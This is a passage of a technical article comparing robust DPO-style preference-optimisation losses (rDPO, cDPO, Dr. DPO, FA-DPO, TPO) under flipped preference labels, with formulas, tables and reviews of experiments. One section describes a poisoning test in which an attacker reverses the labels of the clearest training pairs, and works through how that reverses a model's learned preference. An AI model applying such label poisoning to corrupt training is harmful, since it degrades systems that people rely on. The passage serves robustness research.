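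The first pair of the two-pair dataset has a margin of 2.25 and a DPO loss of 0.10. At ε = 0.2, R is −0.65 if the recorded label is correct and 3.10 if it is flipped. The average of R is therefore 0.8 × (−0.65) + 0.2 × 3.10 = 0.10, which equals the DPO loss.

### A bonus and a penalty

cDPO's loss is loss(m) + εm, which penalises large margins. rDPO's loss rewards them. In both cases the extra term is a straight line in m, so it changes the pull of every pair by the same amount. Compared with DPO, cDPO subtracts ε from the pull and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The table shows both corrections at ε = 0.2 on the two-pair dataset.

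| | Pair the model agrees with (m = 2.25) | Pair the model contradicts (m = −0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO: loss, pull | 0.55, −0.10 | 0.89, 0.43 |
| DPO: loss, pull | 0.10, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.63 |
| rDPO: loss, pull | −0.65, 0.43 | 1.18, 0.97 |

Under rDPO the contradicted pair pulls 2.3 times as hard as the other, compared with 6.6 times under DPO. Like Dr. DPO, rDPO therefore gives pairs that the model agrees with a larger share of the total pull than DPO does. However, rDPO pulls harder on every pair, whereas Dr. DPO pulls less on the contradicted ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO also moves faster in the wrong direction when a label is flipped, but argue that it still does better on average because correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

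The effect on a fully flexible model is easy to calculate. With many votes on the same two responses, a share q of them for response A, minimising the average rDPO loss gives A a probability of

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

This exactly undoes uniform flips, whereas cDPO's optimum applies them a second time. The next table gives the probability that each method learns for the preferred response, with ε = 0.2 for both corrections.

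| Method | True 95%, recorded as 77% | True 60%, recorded as 56% | Real 80/20 split, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 65% | 53% | 67% |
| cDPO | 66% | 54% | 68% |
| DPO | 77% | 56% | 80% |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 2.5 | 88% | 60% | 91% |
| rDPO | 95% | 60% | 100% |

Of the flip-rate corrections, cDPO shrinks margins, as KLDPO and the label-uncertainty methods do, while rDPO enlarges them, as Dr. DPO does. On pairs close to a tie, KLDPO at temperature τ has the same effect on a flexible model as cDPO with a flip rate of 1/(2(1 + τ)). This rate is 25% at τ = 1 and between 45% and 50% at the published temperatures of 0.005 to 0.1.

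The last column shows the drawback of enlarging margins. If 20% of people really prefer the other response, rDPO treats all their labels as mistakes and fits a model in which nobody prefers that response.

cDPO makes more sense as protection against memorisation than as a correction. With one vote per pair, it stops at a margin of 1.39 for ε = 0.2, even on a flipped label. rDPO has no such stopping point. Its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the pull never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), so a model that trained for long enough would push every margin towards infinity, including those of the flipped pairs. Unbiasedness doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the average over random flips and a dataset contains only one draw of them.

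### High flip rates

The correction becomes unstable as ε approaches one half. When the model has no preference (m = 0), each pair pulls with strength 0.5/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO. At a 40% flip rate, out of every 100 pairs, the 60 with correct labels each pull with strength 2.5 in the right direction, and the 40 with flipped labels each pull equally hard in the wrong direction. The average pull is 0.5, the same as with clean labels, but it is a small difference between large opposing pulls.

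| Flip rate ε | Margin bonus, ε/(1 − 2ε) | Pull of each pair at a tie | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.63 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.83 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 25 times |
| 45% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 100 times |

The last column comes from a theorem of Chowdhury and colleagues. With n pairs and d parameters, they bound the error in rDPO's learned parameters by a multiple of

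[1/(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n),

so keeping the same error takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. The theorem requires a known ε, and this simple form of it also needs a language model with log-probabilities linear in its features and a reference model that covers those features well. Much of the cost comes from the flips themselves. Near a tie, they shrink the surplus of correct votes by a factor of 1 − 2ε and leave the randomness of the votes about the same, so any method would need more votes to find the preferred response.

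This bound has a more useful target than KLDPO's, because it measures the distance to the parameters that clean labels would give.

Chowdhury and colleagues also show that the variance stays bounded if one drops the division by 1 − 2ε, which does not change the optimum. That doesn't remove the instability, because the useful part of the gradient shrinks too. It does reveal what rDPO turns into. Without the division, the loss is

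(1 − 2ε) × loss(m) − ε × m,

and as ε approaches one half, only the straight line is left. This is the one convex loss that tolerates uniform flips at any rate below one half without knowing the rate. rDPO can therefore be read as a mixture of DPO and that loss, with ε setting the proportions.

The construction also extends to rankings. Suppose there are N possible rankings and an error replaces the correct one with any of the others, all equally likely. The unbiased loss is then

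[(N − 1) × loss(recorded ranking) − ε × (sum of the losses of all N rankings)] / [(1 − ε)N − 1].

With four responses, there are N = 24 possible rankings, and the denominator reaches zero only at an error rate of about 96%, so the correction is much more stable than for pairs. But it requires a sum over every possible ranking, whereas the worst-case loss for ranked lists requires only a sort. The correction also assumes that all wrong rankings are equally likely, which is false when raters swap two similar responses.

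### Wrong and uneven flip rates

Developers rarely know ε. If the actual rate is e and rDPO assumes ε, a flexible model learns a probability that satisfies

learned probability − ½ = [(1 − 2e)/(1 − 2ε)] × (p − ½).

The model still favours the right response as long as both rates are below one half, but its confidence can be far off. The table uses an assumed flip rate of 20%.

| Flip rate that rDPO assumes | Learned, true 95% | Learned, true 60% |
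|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 77% | 56% |
| 10% | 84% | 58% |
| 20% | 95% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% | 65% |
| 40% | 100% | 80% |

Underestimating the flip rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place, while overestimating it turns clear majorities into certainties. An assumed rate of 30%, for example, does this to every true preference above 83%. In the earlier audit example, having people judge 200 pairs again gave an estimated rate between 14% and 26%. With assumed rates in that range, rDPO would learn a true 95% preference as anything from 88% to complete certainty. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose a rate at the low end.

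Sampling error causes the same problem even when ε is exactly right. If 95% of people prefer A and each of ten votes has a 20% chance of being flipped, at least eight of the recorded votes will favour A 59% of the time. When that happens, rDPO's best margin for the pair is infinite.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation. With noisy held-out labels, ordinary DPO loss favours ε = 0 for the reason given in the previous section. rDPO's own loss doesn't work for tuning ε either, because raising the assumed flip rate lowers the loss of every model that agrees with most of the labels.

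The correction also fails when the flip rate varies between pairs. Suppose half the pairs have no flips, the other half have 40%, and rDPO assumes the average of 20%. It then turns a true 90% preference into certainty in the clean half and 63% in the noisy half, so the model is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. If the errors depend on answer length, the correction makes them worse. In the earlier example, 70% of people preferred the accurate answer but only 40% of the recorded votes did. With ε = 0.2, rDPO lowers the recorded share to 33%, while cDPO raises it to 44%.

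FA-DPO handles uneven errors by estimating a flip probability for each pair. Its loss seems closer to one that Chowdhury and colleagues consider and reject, which scores the model on the probability of the label as recorded, flips included:

−log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)].

They object that this loss is biased, since its average over flips differs from the DPO loss, but it still has the right optimum. If s is the model's probability that a response is preferred, the loss is lowest when (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s) equals the share of recorded labels that prefer the response. At that point s equals the true share, as with rDPO. The losses differ in how strongly each pair pulls on the model. The table uses ε = 0.2 and shows Dr. DPO's pull before rescaling.

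| Model's probability for the recorded label | cDPO | DPO | rDPO | Loss on recorded labels | Dr. DPO, β' = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The loss on recorded labels gives less weight to pairs whose labels strongly disagree with the model's preferences, so it resembles Dr. DPO more than rDPO does. The gradient that Xu, Ye and colleagues describe for FA-DPO fits the same formula with a separate ε for each pair. It equals the DPO gradient at ε = 0, is zero at ε = 0.5, where the label carries no information, and reverses direction above that. It also shrinks toward zero when the estimated flip rate is high but the model assigns high probability to the recorded label.

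### A temperature that matches a flip rate

Dr. DPO multiplies the recorded log-odds by β'/(β' − 1). To undo flips on a pair with true log-odds a and recorded log-odds b, this factor has to equal a/b, which requires

β' = a/(a − b).

Near a tie, log-odds are proportional to the distance from 50%, and flips shrink that distance by 1 − 2ε. So b is (1 − 2ε)a, and the formula becomes

β' = 1/(2ε).

For a 20% flip rate this gives 2.5. Clearer preferences need a lower temperature.

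| Flip rate | Near a tie | True 75% | True 90% | True 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

No single temperature reproduces rDPO's correction, because rDPO scales each recorded share's distance from 50%, while Dr. DPO scales the share's log-odds. At a 20% flip rate, the β' of 1.7 that recovers a true 95% preference turns a true 60% preference into 64%, a modest error compared with those caused by a wrong ε. At the same flip rate, rDPO predicts a 100% preference once the recorded share reaches 80%, whereas Dr. DPO with β' above 1 does so only when every vote agrees.

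Every value in the table is above Dr. DPO's default of 1, which would correspond to a flip rate of 50% for pairs near a tie. The default therefore overcorrects at any realistic flip rate when the model is fully flexible and each pair has many votes. It still works well in practice, presumably because real datasets have one vote per pair and training stops long before the optimum.

For near ties, multiplying DPO's β by 1 − 2ε would have the same effect as either method. But in Wu and colleagues' movie-review experiment, lowering β did not make up for a 40% flip rate, which again suggests that real training differs from the idealised case.

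rDPO's loss can also help to choose Dr. DPO's temperature. In the earlier example with 20% flips, the loss on recorded held-out labels favoured the model trained with DPO over the better one trained with Dr. DPO. Scoring both models with R(m) at ε = 0.2 on the same recorded labels gives 0.32 and 0.20 on average, which are the correct values. The assumed rate has to be roughly right. Below about 14%, R(m) would still pick the wrong model.

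### rDPO against DPO and cDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO first on movie reviews. GPT-2 large continued the opening 20 tokens of a review, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuation was. From the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, they took 10,000 for training and reversed each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO's average score was 0.99, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. With noisy labels, DPO averaged 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

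These results fit the theory, including cDPO ranking below DPO. The setting is also the most favourable one for rDPO, since the flips were uniform and the filter had removed the closest comparisons. The reported spreads are between generated reviews, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

The same comparison on the older procedure with a separate reward model gave scores of 0.78 for plain training, 0.87 with cDPO's loss and 0.94 with rDPO's loss. Here the margin penalty helped, possibly because it kept the reward model from memorising flipped labels, which matters more when a second stage of training exploits the reward model's mistakes.

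The experiments on Anthropic-HH used an assumed flip rate of 0.1 and measured how much each method improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred response, relative to the model before preference training. With Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the improvement was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. With GPT-2 large, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, in the same order.

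Wu and colleagues take the benefit of assuming a flip rate of 0.1 as a sign that Anthropic-HH already contains wrong labels. That is possible, but rDPO's loss also has a larger gradient than DPO's on every pair, and DPO might have improved just as much with a higher learning rate or a lower β.

### rDPO against Dr. DPO on Anthropic-HH

In the test with random flips described earlier, Wu and colleagues also compared Dr. DPO with cDPO and rDPO. They trained each method for one epoch at β = 0.1. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs and win rates judged by GPT-4, in per cent.

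| Measure | Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 63.63 | 63.48 | 64.37 | 66.22 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 61.28 | 61.48 | 62.53 | 64.19 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 58.54 | 58.69 | 60.56 | 62.65 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 55.23 | 55.31 | 57.11 | 58.83 |
| Win rate | 0% | 54.36 | 51.46 | 52.15 | 56.67 |
| Win rate | 40% | 49.00 | 45.68 | 53.54 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO is the most accurate at every flip rate, but flips reduce its accuracy about as much as they reduce rDPO's. Between 0% and 40% flips, Dr. DPO lost 7.4 points of accuracy, rDPO 7.3 and DPO 8.4. Dr. DPO's lead over rDPO was 1.9 points without added flips and 1.7 with 40%. Like its lead over DPO, this lead could come from errors already in Anthropic-HH or have little to do with errors.

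The results for IPO, a preference loss that uses squared error and doesn't model label noise, are some evidence for the second explanation. On average, IPO's accuracy was 3.8% higher than DPO's in relative terms, while rDPO's was 2.2% higher than DPO's.

Dr. DPO's win rate is eight points higher than rDPO's when 40% of the pairs are flipped, but as noted earlier, Dr. DPO's oddly rises with noise. It rose again, from 53.6% to 56.7%, in a second evaluation at a temperature of 0.7, while DPO's barely changed. That evaluation did not include rDPO.

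Wrong labels cannot teach a model what people like, so something else must explain the rise. Noisy labels may have changed the model less, and GPT-4 may have preferred the milder result. The rise may also be due to chance if too few responses were judged. With 300 prompts, for instance, the standard error of a single win rate would be almost three percentage points.

Wu and colleagues don't report the flip rate that rDPO assumed. This matters a great deal at 40% flips, where an assumed rate of 0.1 would have corrected only a small part of the noise. They also report no repeated runs. In a further comparison with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, for which they don't mention added flips, the win rates were 63.7% for Dr. DPO, 60.5% for rDPO, 59.1% for DPO and 53.5% for cDPO.

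### Ten runs of each method

Nishimori and colleagues repeated every run with ten random seeds. Their experiments don't include Dr. DPO, but their sigmoid loss has the same optimum as Dr. DPO at β' = 1, so their results serve roughly as a comparison with Dr. DPO over repeated runs. The table shows win rates on Anthropic-HH in per cent, with the standard deviation over the ten seeds.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
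|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 ± 1.4 | 81.8 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 1.3 | 79.6 ± 1.1 |
| cDPO | 84.3 ± 1.3 | 80.8 ± 1.8 | 80.6 ± 1.2 | 79.7 ± 1.5 |
| rDPO | 84.4 ± 1.4 | 81.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.1 | 79.7 ± 1.5 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 83.9 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 |

rDPO did no better than DPO at any flip rate. On a second dataset, which they call UFB, it scored 55.2% at 40% flips and DPO scored 55.5%. The sigmoid loss beat rDPO by 2.4 points at 40% flips on Anthropic-HH, more than three times the standard error of that difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Its lead was 1.4 points without added flips, so here some of the advantage does come from handling noise. A single run can easily land a point or two away from its average, which is about the size of rDPO's lead over DPO in Wu and colleagues' accuracy results.

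rDPO gained nothing even though the flips were uniform, which is surprising given the theory. But the theory describes the optimum, and a model trained briefly on one vote per pair may never get close enough to it for the correction to matter.

### Random and targeted flips

Jian and Yang (2026) ran a poisoning test, in which an attacker deliberately reverses some of the training labels. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the emotion data described earlier, reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels, and kept the validation and test labels clean. One attack picked pairs at random, and the other picked the pairs whose two responses differed most according to the reward model, so the errors fell on the clearest cases.

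This test uses TPO with its group and prompt components switched off, leaving only the label term. It therefore compares a margin bonus (rDPO), optimistic reweighting (Dr. DPO) and a margin penalty (TPO).

rDPO did best under random flips, as Jian and Yang expected, and TPO was generally ahead of DPO and close to Dr. DPO. Under targeted flips, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO beat every other method at high rates. They credit TPO's success to its penalty on large margins. The results are in a plot, so the size of these gaps is hard to judge.

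A small calculation shows why the order might change. Suppose the model can use only one feature, the difference in quality between two responses, and its margin on a pair is a weight w times that difference. Correctly labeled pairs have a difference of 1, and the attacker has reversed the clearest pairs, which have a difference of 3. When training starts, a reversed pair moves w three times as far as a correct one, so the reversed pairs outweigh the correct ones once they exceed a quarter of the data. The table shows the final value of w, which is positive if the model prefers better responses.

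| Method | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.27 | −0.20 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 1 | grows without limit | −0.36 |
| TPO label term, ρ = 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Dr. DPO ignores the pairs that disagree with the direction in which the model starts. These are the reversed pairs when the attack is small and the correct pairs when it is large. The margin penalty keeps the model at a tie in both cases, which is worse than Dr. DPO under a 20% attack and better under a 30% attack. A real model has many features and would not reverse its preferences so completely, but the ranking of the methods matches what Jian and Yang found.

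The way settings were chosen limits what the test shows about rDPO and Dr. DPO. For rDPO, the search covered flip rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, although up to 40% of the labels were flipped. rDPO still came first under random flips and might have done better with a higher setting. For Dr. DPO, the search covered temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The matching temperatures for flip rates of 10% to 40% are all above 1, so the search may have missed Dr. DPO's best values. The settings were chosen using clean validation labels, which a developer with noisy data would not have.

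### What the comparisons leave untested

When preference labels were flipped at random, rDPO clearly beat DPO in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, ranked first in Jian and Yang's, beat DPO but not Dr. DPO in Wu and colleagues', and matched DPO in Nishimori and colleagues'. The four experiments differ in data, training length and tuning, and only Nishimori and colleagues repeated their runs enough times to estimate the error reliably.

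In all of these tests, researchers created the label errors by reversing labels. Most of the flips were uniform, as rDPO and cDPO assume, so these corrections would probably suit a real dataset less well. The only uneven errors fell on the clearest pairs, but raters seem more likely to mislabel close ones. None of the tests compared a robust method with a flip-rate correction on near-tie errors or on a length bias, and Kim and colleagues included no flip-rate correction in their tests of DPO-PRO.

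Reward models define the correct answers in the movie and emotion tests, so a method can score well by matching the reward model without producing text that people prefer. On Anthropic-HH, the held-out labels may contain the same errors as the training labels. Win rates judged by GPT-4 may favour longer answers, and none of the experiments used human judges.

The largest model in these comparisons has 13 billion parameters. A larger model can fit more pairs individually, including the flipped ones. When a model does this, rDPO's bonus keeps rewarding a larger margin on each pair, while cDPO's penalty limits the margin. The two methods could therefore rank differently at a larger scale.
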